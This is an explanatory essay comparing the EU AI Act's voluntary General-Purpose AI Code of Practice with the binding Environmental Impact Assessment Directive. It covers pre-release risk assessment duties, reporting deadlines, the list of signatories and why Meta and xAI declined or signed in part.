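# The EU's voluntary AI Code of Practice compared with the binding Environmental Impact Assessment Directive

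## How the AI Act and the EIA Directive require assessment in advance

In a pre-market assessment, a maker studies the harm its product might do before putting it on sale. Developers of large building projects similarly study the effects on the environment before a public authority decides whether work may start. The European Union requires both. Its AI Act, a 2024 law, obliges the companies behind the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Its Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Directive dates from 1985 and requires advance study of motorways, airports, nuclear power stations and many other projects. The current version is Directive 2011/92/EU, as amended in 2014.

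The case for assessing early is much the same in both fields. An assessment made after a motorway is built or an AI model is released can at best guide repairs. A motorway through a wetland is hard to remove, and a model cannot be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters, the numbers set during training that make it work.

AI companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but a motorway builder cannot opt out of an environmental assessment. Describing the AI arrangement as voluntary and the environmental one as binding is still only about half right, because of the kinds of law involved.

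### Regulation, directive, code and standard

An EU regulation applies directly to companies and people in every Member State. The AI Act is a regulation, so it directly sets the duties of a Californian company that offers a model in Europe. A directive binds the Member States to a result and leaves them to write the national rules, a step called transposition, by a set deadline. The deadline was 3 July 1988 for the first EIA Directive and 16 May 2017 for the 2014 amendments, according to the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a guide to the Directive and to the EU Court of Justice's rulings on it. The developer of a motorway therefore answers to national law, such as a planning or roads act, which may be rather different in another Member State.

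A code of practice under the AI Act is a voluntary document that details how companies can meet duties the Act states in general terms. The code discussed here is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code), which independent experts drafted over nine months with comments from AI companies, civil society and other specialists. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the chapters on Transparency and Copyright are open to all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on Safety and Security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the Member States sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance.

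A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Anyone who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume they comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms that the Code brings no such presumption. Providers may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears.

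Both sides of the comparison therefore have two layers. The AI Act is a binding regulation with an optional code, while the EIA Directive is implemented through national laws that bind developers in each country. "Voluntary versus binding" is only partly accurate because it compares the lower layer for AI, the Code, with the upper layer for the environment, the Directive. A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet every duty in the Act, so it can choose how to assess but not whether to. A road developer must meet the requirements of national law, which can be weaker than the Directive's where a parliament has transposed it late or badly.

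### The duties that bind every provider

The AI Act imposes duties on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The European Commission's working test is whether a model can generate language and was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

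The Commission is reviewing that higher threshold, with reason. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many well short of the frontier, in a statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

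Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official edition with the amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists four duties:

- Write technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, or to national authorities.
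- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. These are duties to document and disclose. The duty to assess risk is in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source providers of these models are not exempt.

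Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion and theft.

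The article does not specify when the evaluation must be complete. Under a recital to the Act, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty, a model should be evaluated in particular before it first goes on the market. Only the Code sets a detailed timetable. A company that stays outside the Code must still assess its models, but it has no published timetable for doing so and must use "alternative adequate means" to show the Commission that it complies.

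All these duties took effect in stages. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that the AI Office began enforcement a year later, on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from a society of technology lawyers, likewise states that the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

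A model released in September 2025 therefore had to comply from its first day, though the AI Office could not have fined its provider for the first eleven months. A model released in March 2025 has two more years to comply. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

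### One model on its way to release

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter takes on ten commitments, which it meets largely through two documents. It sets out its general approach to managing systemic risk in the Framework, and it explains to the AI Office how it applied that approach to a specific model in the Model Report.

The Framework is organised around risk tiers. A tier is a measurable level of risk that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. For each risk, the company must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at a model that helps a trained biologist work faster, and a higher one at a model that can guide a novice through the whole job. The Framework describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier and gives the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds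 the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also cover who in the company is responsible for risk, when in a model's life the company will run lighter tests, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead.

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

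Before release, the signatory runs a full assessment. It identifies the risks and analyses each one, using model evaluations, information from outside sources and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Measure 4.2 of the chapter allows the signatory to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the signatory decides this itself, using criteria it wrote.

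In the Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, under what conditions that argument would fail, and how it decided to go ahead. The report contains the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can interpret the scores itself. The company must also include any available reports from independent evaluators, and if it used no such evaluators, it must justify that.

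Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 18 January 2027 that it is developing a model with systemic risk, and releases the model on 1 March.

| Step | Deadline in the chapter | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Company approves its Framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and two weeks before release | 15 February |
| AI Office gets access to the full Framework | Five business days after approval | 22 February |
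| AI Office gets access to the Model Report | By the time of release | 1 March |
| AI Office gets the Model Report after the longest permitted delay | 15 business days later | 22 March |

On this calendar, the AI Office could receive the Framework as little as a week before the model's public release, which is close to the worst case. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. For a large model, that may be months before release, so the Framework is also due earlier. A company with earlier models on the market will usually have a Framework already.

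The Model Report has the tighter deadline of the two, but a signatory can still submit it on the day of release, and in some cases later. A signatory may take an extra 15 business days only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and anything about the model that materially changes the wider picture of risk. The AI Office can then receive the evaluation results three weeks after the model's release to users.

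The chapter contains no approval step before release. The signatory has to deliver the report to the AI Office but does not have to wait for a reply. The public has no part in the decision either. A signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information.

The obligations continue after release. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for safety, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. These continuing duties differ from a one-off permit and suit a product that its maker keeps changing.

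### One motorway on its way to consent

The EIA Directive sorts projects into two lists. Annex I covers projects that always need an assessment, including nuclear power stations, long-distance railways, motorways and airports with a basic runway length of 2,100 metres or more. Annex II covers projects that may need one, such as urban development, inland waterways and flood-relief works. For these, each Member State decides case by case or sets thresholds, taking account of size, location, pollution and the combined effect with other projects. This decision is called screening. Since the 2014 amendments, the responsible authority has had 90 days to make it after receiving the developer's information, with extensions in exceptional circumstances.

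Suppose a national roads agency wants to build a motorway. Motorways are listed in Annex I, so the project skips screening. Under the national law that transposes the Directive, the agency needs development consent, which is the permission to build, and the competent authority may not grant it before the assessment is complete. This rule gives the Directive its force by tying the assessment to a permission that the developer needs anyway.

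The agency starts by writing a report, which must describe the road, its likely significant effects and the measures that would avoid, reduce or offset the harm. The effects include those on people's health, species and habitats, soil, water, air, climate, landscape and cultural heritage. The agency must also present the reasonable alternatives it considered, give the main reasons for its choice, and add a summary for lay readers.

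The report then goes to environmental, local and regional authorities for their opinions. The public has at least 30 days to comment, and if the road is likely to affect a neighbouring Member State, people there can comment too. The authority deciding on the road must take the report, opinions and comments into account, and publish its decision with the main reasons and any conditions. Interested parties can challenge the decision in court. Because a roads agency and the authority that judges its plans may both be part of the same government, the 2014 amendments require authorities to avoid conflicts of interest.

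The Directive sets no level of damage at which the authority must refuse a project. An authority can approve a motorway even after learning from the report that it will destroy an old woodland, provided that the authority gives its reasons and the developer takes steps to reduce the harm. On paper the Code is stricter, since a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable has undertaken not to go ahead. Its weakness is that the signatory makes this finding without needing anyone else's agreement.

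### Where each can be stopped

Someone other than the developer has the power to intervene at three points. Before construction starts, the authority can halt the motorway by declining to decide while the report is missing or incomplete, or by refusing consent after reading the report. A court can intervene after that.

The company that provides an AI model is the first able to stop it, and the AI Office is the second. If the company's own assessment finds the risks unacceptable, the Code commits it to hold the model back, restrict access to it or add safeguards. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, ask for access to the model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, fine the provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply whether or not the provider has signed the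 Code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

However, the AI Office has to choose to use these powers of intervention. The European Commission intends to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's methods with the provider, and to use formal powers if these are not enough. A hard question from staff during development could well delay a launch. But a model can go on sale without any action by the AI Office, unlike a motorway, which cannot be built until the planning authority approves it.

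How much this matters depends on how the model is released. If customers reach it through the company's own servers, the company can switch it off on the day the AI Office asks, so even a late intervention prevents most of the later harm. But once the company has published the model's parameters, it can stop only its own distribution, and copies that other people have already made will keep working.

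## The case for a voluntary code, and the developers that signed

The AI Act states AI developers' duties in general terms and leaves most of the detail to the Code. Lawmakers agreed on this division late in the negotiations, after AI companies pressed governments for lighter rules. Two of those companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, later signed the Code.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

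The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the debate, though neither the European Parliament nor the Council, where the Member States' governments sit, proposed a code of practice. The Parliament asked for specific legal duties on what people then called foundation models. The Council wanted the Commission to be able to extend the rules for high-risk AI systems to general-purpose ones.

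In November 2023, during final talks between the EU's three institutions, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes their request for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Companies could choose whether to join, and the code would bind those that did, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that each company would publish a technical data sheet on its models, including bias study results and intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory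 self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' position to pressure from their domestic AI companies and warned that the reversal could jeopardise the entire Act. The Commission responded with a compromise text that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the regime overall.

The negotiators met in private, so it is hard to trace how they got from there to the final wording. The joint paper is the most likely source of the codes of practice, since neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for them. But the Act added these codes to binding duties backed by fines, which the three governments had wanted to avoid or at least postpone. "Mandatory self-regulation" describes the outcome fairly well, though it sounded like a contradiction in 2023. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must then satisfy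 the Commission in some other way.

### Why the details are in a code

Legislators are badly placed to write test procedures for a technology that changes every few months. If Parliament had fixed a list of tests in 2023, the AI Office would now be enforcing tests designed for models several generations old. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar argument from its own experience when it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code. It had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for managing dangerous capabilities, several times in just under two years. One revision clarified which actors a security standard covered, because the company now understood the threats better. Anthropic added that the industry was still working out how best to assess the risks the Code covers, and that different risks need different methods.

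This is a good argument for keeping technical detail out of the Act, but a weaker one for making the detail optional. Under the Act, the Commission could have adopted common rules for every provider if the drafting of the Code had failed. The EIA Directive also leaves detail to others, such as the thresholds that Member States may set for Annex II projects, but those thresholds bind every developer once they are in national law.

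Supporters of the Code also argue that developers know their models better than any official, and should help write the rules. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 people and organisations took part, and the experts reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Unlike other participants, model providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting.

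The text shows the companies' influence. The risk tiers in the Safety and Security chapter resemble the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already used in their own policies. OpenAI says its earlier safety work helped make the Code workable. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs, who were judging their own work, called it the best framework of its kind, though they acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The chairs did not need the companies' agreement, however. They could keep a measure that most participants opposed, and sometimes did, whereas European standards bodies write harmonised standards by consensus.

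A developer that knows where its own testing is weak, however, has a reason to keep the rules vague on that point. Some members of the European Parliament suspected something similar. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that they accused the Commission of allowing late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes.

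Environmental law also relies on the developer's knowledge. A roads agency, for example, writes the report on its own motorway, but outsiders comment on that report before anyone grants consent. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to have it carry out the assessment, but doesn't justify making it the only judge of the result.

The remaining argument is that companies comply more readily with rules they helped to write. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, used it to invite companies to sign in July 2025: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Andrews's publication that companies had won important concessions and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code.

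It is hard to say how much this mattered, because the European Commission also rewarded signing. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reports that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

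In Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025), the European office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that signatories are at a disadvantage compared with companies that stay out. If that were right, signing would show real goodwill, since the company would be accepting a disadvantage. The Commission's stated practice makes this less likely, because a company outside the Code must explain its own methods and may receive more requests for information. For a large developer, signing may be the easier way to meet a duty it has anyway.

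### What the largest signatories gave as their reasons

Mistral committed to the Code first. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published it, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mistral's reasons are less well documented than those of the American companies, but the decision fits its earlier position, and the French government had asked for a code in 2023.

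OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the text as it stood. Its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, presents the Code as reinforcing measures the company already had, such as its 2023 Preparedness Framework and the system cards it publishes with major models to describe their abilities, limits and tested risks. OpenAI's main reservation was that compliance should be as simple as possible for European start-ups. Much of the announcement describes a plan to work with European governments on data centres, schools and funds for new companies. OpenAI said fairly openly that it wanted a good relationship with those governments.

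Anthropic's reason for signing was the closest to the purpose of the Safety and Security chapter. It had long argued that frontier developers should have to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and it saw the Code as a baseline for doing so that built on Anthropic's own policy. It emphasized assessing catastrophic risks, particularly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its reservation was about flexibility, and it promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code robust and adaptable.

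Google signed more grudgingly. It hoped the Code would help Europeans get access to AI tools promptly and acknowledged that the final version was better than the first. But Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* also warns that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The worry about approvals is a little odd because providers need no approval before release, but Google may have meant informal delays. It still did not opt out of any part of the Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

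Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 18 July that the company would probably sign the code but still had to read the documents. In an interview published in The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), Smith welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. The company confirmed its signature on 31 July. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive (2025), Nanna-Louise Linde, its head of European government affairs, said Microsoft aimed to build trust in its models, support the European AI sector and demonstrate its long-standing compliance with EU law. Linde added that the AI Act was complex and would benefit from simplification.

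These are public relations texts, and a company's lawyers may have had other reasons for signing. But OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the Code as an extension of what they were already doing, and neither names a practice it would have to change. That suggests that the experts wrote something leading developers could carry out, and that signing may have changed those two companies' behaviour rather little, at least at first.

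### The list from August 2025 to September 2026

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Kroet counted 26 signatories in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission named it separately. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories and again named xAI separately.

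| Status in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Listed since August 2025 (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
| Joined after August 2025 (3) | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| On the first list but no longer there (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA (later re-inventa), Virtuo Turing |
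| Safety and Security chapter only (1) | xAI |

The European Commission's list grew to 28 names plus xAI after Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, joined. All the original signatories were still on the list then, though it later shrank. On 3 February 2026 the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) gave the same total, 29. It also reported that the AI Office had just set up a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the Office, to help them apply the Code consistently.

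By 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, the European Commission's page listed only 21 signatories besides xAI. All eight departures therefore seem to have happened in the preceding six months, and AI Studio Delta joined in the same period.

The Commission has not explained on its page why any of the eight left, but its rules make an innocent explanation plausible. According to the Commission, even a company that might provide a general-purpose model one day can sign, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. Some of the eight may have signed in 2025 as a gesture, without a model of their own, and had little to gain from staying once the AI Office could fine providers. The Commission may equally have removed firms that turned out not to be providers, but both explanations are guesses. None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models, so their departure hardly affects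 how many of the most capable models the Code covers.

### Which signatories the safety chapter concerns

The duty to assess systemic risk applies to few of the companies on the list. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in 2025. All three developers signed the full code. xAI signed only the chapter containing this duty, so it clearly considered that chapter relevant to itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral also develop large general-purpose models and plausibly belong in the group, which would bring it to about seven.

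The other 15 full signatories include companies as different as IBM, one of the world's largest technology companies, Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, and Bria AI, which makes image-generation models. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are probably the useful parts of the Code for most of them. A company that has no model with systemic risk, and no plan to build one, may still sign the safety chapter, but it must then specify which of its models it will treat under those rules.

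A small firm's signature is therefore weak evidence that the Code gets dangerous models assessed before release. If ten more such firms signed, the list of signatories would grow by almost half, but the AI Office might receive no additional Model Reports.

Raw signatory counts can be a misleading way to compare the AI Act's two codes. The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content has 266 signatories, according to the European Commission, which calls this strong backing. That is about twelve times as many as the General-Purpose AI Code has, but the labelling code is open to companies that use generative AI as well as those that provide it, a far larger group than the developers of general-purpose models.

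### What share of the leading developers signed

A fairer test is to compare the Code's signatories with a list of leading developers drawn up for another purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pact on AI safety, with commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the pact as part of a self-regulatory approach. Three of the six have signed the whole EU Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which refused to sign, and Nvidia, which is best known for its chips, are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Four of the six are therefore signed up to the safety chapter, which matters most for risk assessment.

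That sample is small and contains only American companies. It also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral, which all signed the Code. With them, seven of nine developers (78%) have accepted the safety chapter. But no Chinese developer is on the EU list, and some belong in any serious count. Adding three would reduce the share to seven of twelve (58%), and adding five would reduce it to half.

The February newsletter's claim that signatories include most providers of the most advanced models on the EU market is reasonable on these figures. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least the safety chapter, as has Europe's best-known developer. That is a good result for a voluntary instrument, and better than the companies' complaints during the drafting might have suggested.

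Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, unlike motorway builders, who cannot opt out of the environmental rules. Each developer that hasn't signed matters, because one company can release a model that millions of people use.

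## The case against signing: Meta, xAI and others outside the Code

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published it and a week after OpenAI committed to it. Two weeks later, xAI agreed to one chapter and rejected the other two. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of China's leading developers, have not signed any of it.

### Meta's two complaints

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal in a LinkedIn statement reproduced in Khayat's *AI Act* (2026). He complained that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but named no particular measure. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. Kaplan shared their worry that over-reach would slow the development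 and release of frontier models in Europe and hurt the European companies that wanted to build on them. Meta had already accused the Commission of stifling innovation with its work on general-purpose models (Kroet, 2025).

Part of this complaint is about the Act, which Meta must obey whether or not it signs the Code. The businesses behind the letter later got a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, but not to the duties that matter most to Meta as a developer.

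The complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis, even though the Commission advertises the Code as a source of certainty. A signatory promises to decide whether a model's risks are "acceptable", and the AI Office may later disagree with its reading of that word. But a company outside the Code has to interpret equally vague phrases, such as the Act's requirement for state-of-the-art evaluation, and has no agreed procedure to point to. Staying out therefore seems the less certain choice, unless a company already knows that it can't or won't do some of what the Code requires.

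Meta may have declined to sign partly because of how it released its models. In 2025 it was best known for its Llama models, whose parameters anyone could download. When a model runs on other people's computers, the developer has more trouble monitoring it after release or stopping it from reproducing copyrighted text. Kaplan did not make this argument, and it explains less now than it would have in 2025. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta kept the parameters of its first Muse Spark model private in April 2026. By early September, Meta planned to publish the parameters of version 1.2 and had not decided about version 1.3, its most capable model. A model with systemic risk must meet the safety duties even if its parameters are public.

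The European Commission still does not list Meta as a signatory to the Code, but Meta has become a little more willing to sign EU codes in general. By the end of July 2026 it had joined the separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which helps companies meet another of the AI Act's duties. The Italian commentator De Biase (2026) concluded in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta had opposed European rules on ideological grounds but had evidently decided that the European scheme was intelligent.

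A company could accept the labelling code on its merits without thinking any better of the General-Purpose AI Code. Labelling a generated image is a small task compared with testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon and sending the results to a regulator.

Meta's absence from the Code also matters more now. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better at coding than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If Wang is right, a developer close to the frontier has not promised to give the AI Office any Model Reports.

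### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers made a more careful charge of over-reach before Kaplan did. His *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, April 2025) argued that the third draft of the Code added requirements the Act does not contain.

Under the Act, the Commission can approve a code by an implementing act, a measure that settles how to apply a law. The EU Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled that an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law it applies, even on minor points. Ebers reasoned that if the Code added duties and the Commission approved it this way, the Commission would exceed its powers by rewriting a compromise that Parliament and the Council had negotiated.

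Ebers objected to who had written the extra requirements and how, without claiming that the requirements were unreasonable. European standards bodies follow a procedure set by regulation, whereas the experts drafting the Code had no comparable rules, very little time and almost 1,000 stakeholders to coordinate. Many of the experts were academics without legal expertise or experience of writing standards.

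Ebers gave examples from the draft, and some of them look different in the final text.

The draft required providers of models with systemic risk to obtain an external assessment of those risks, including model evaluations, before putting the models on the market. Ebers objected that the Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not require independent outsiders to carry them out. The final Safety and Security chapter still requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator.

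The example still holds, but it is less clear-cut than Ebers suggested. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, but it does require state-of-the-art methods, and the recital Ebers cites alongside it lists independent external testing as an option where appropriate. The drafters could fairly argue that outside testing is part of the state of the art for the most capable models, though they went further than the recital by making it the default.

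On copyright, the draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out how protected content in their data had been gathered, and in particular whether the crawler had obeyed robots.txt. A crawler is a program that copies web pages in bulk, and robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The final text has no such check, so critics of the check had already won that point when Meta refused to sign. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final Code, five of them on copyright. In Khayat's summary, a signatory must keep a copyright policy, respect the limits on what it may copy from the web, honour rights holders' reservations, guard against infringing output and give rights holders somewhere to complain. The obligation to honour reservations applies to the signatory's own crawling.

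The measure on infringing output best supports Ebers's argument. The draft asked developers to reduce the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly generate infringing content, and to forbid such uses in their terms and conditions. Ebers found neither requirement in the AI Act or the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. The final Code keeps both requirements. The Act requires a policy for complying with copyright law, but "policy" has to be read rather broadly to cover what a model produces in someone else's product.

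Kaplan's "far beyond" is hard to defend on this evidence. "Somewhat beyond, in a few places" would have been fair.

Defenders of the Code reply more simply that it creates no duty for anyone who does not sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes it as a set of guidelines that are not legally binding. A provider that thinks the Code's requirement for outside evaluation goes beyond Article 55 can decline to sign, as Meta did, and defend its own methods under the Act. A signatory that comes to agree can withdraw. The argument about implementing acts is also somewhat weaker here, because providers could rely on the Code as soon as the AI Office and the AI Board had assessed it as adequate. That argument would matter much more if the Commission later used an implementing act to give the Code general validity across the EU.

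The reply is right in law but only partly reassuring in practice. The European Commission suggests that companies outside the Code provide a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the Code's. Meta may therefore have to explain why it doesn't meet a requirement that the Code adds to the Act. Ebers foresaw this and warned that the Code would probably shape how the Commission interpreted the Act's duties, even if signing was optional in theory. But to fine Meta for working without outside evaluators, the Commission would still have to show that Meta had breached the Act.

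Environmental law handles the same problem more cleanly, because a national parliament can pass a law that requires more of road builders than the EIA Directive does, and voters can object. The thirteen experts who drafted the Code had no such democratic mandate. Their lack of a mandate is a decent argument for keeping the Code optional but a poor one for refusing to sign it, since a company that signs consents to the extra requirements.

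### The complaint from Washington

When the Commission confirmed the Code on 1 August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported.

Meta is the obvious counterexample, since it is American and had publicly refused to sign two weeks earlier. The Commission did apply milder pressure by offering signatories advantages, and Ebers doubted how free the choice would be in practice. But the accusation makes more sense against the Act than against the Code. Any company that wants to offer a highly capable model in Europe, whether American or French, must assess the model's risks. Similarly, an American firm that wanted to build an airport in Spain would need an environmental assessment, like any other firm.

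### xAI's single chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company declared its support for AI safety but called other requirements of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It described the copyright provisions as over-reach. Given what remains of Ebers's examples, copyright was the better ground for that charge.

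xAI gained less by leaving out two chapters than its language might suggest. The duties behind them are in Article 53 of the Act and bind xAI regardless. The European Commission notes beside xAI's name that it will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". A full signatory can fill in the Model Documentation Form that comes with the Transparency chapter. xAI has to devise its own way of presenting the information and explain to the AI Office why it is good enough.

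It was not obvious that a company could sign only the safety part of the Code, as xAI did. Article 56 of the Act provides for partial adherence only where a provider's models carry no systemic risk. Such a provider may leave out the safety part and limit itself to the Article 53 duties, which apply to all providers.

One can read the Act's silence on this either way. Lawmakers wrote down one exception, so they may have meant all other providers to adopt a code whole. But Articles 53 and 55 each allow providers to rely on a code, so the two sets of duties seem to be separate. The Commission chose the permissive reading. Under its guidance, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in showing compliance "in that respect", which implies that it keeps that help for the chapters it accepts.

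Letting companies sign by chapter was probably the right decision for getting dangerous models assessed. Under an all-or-nothing rule, xAI might well have signed nothing, leaving the AI Office with no promise of a Framework or Model Reports from it. The risk is that other developers will drop whichever chapter they find most burdensome, which for some would be the safety chapter. That hasn't happened so far, as xAI is the only company the Commission lists as having signed by chapter.

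The EIA Directive has no such partial option. An airport developer cannot submit the sections on soil and water and omit wildlife because it considers the wildlife rules excessive. The report would be incomplete, and the authority could not lawfully grant consent based on it.

### The missing Chinese developers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list. An encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also lists the search company Baidu as absent.

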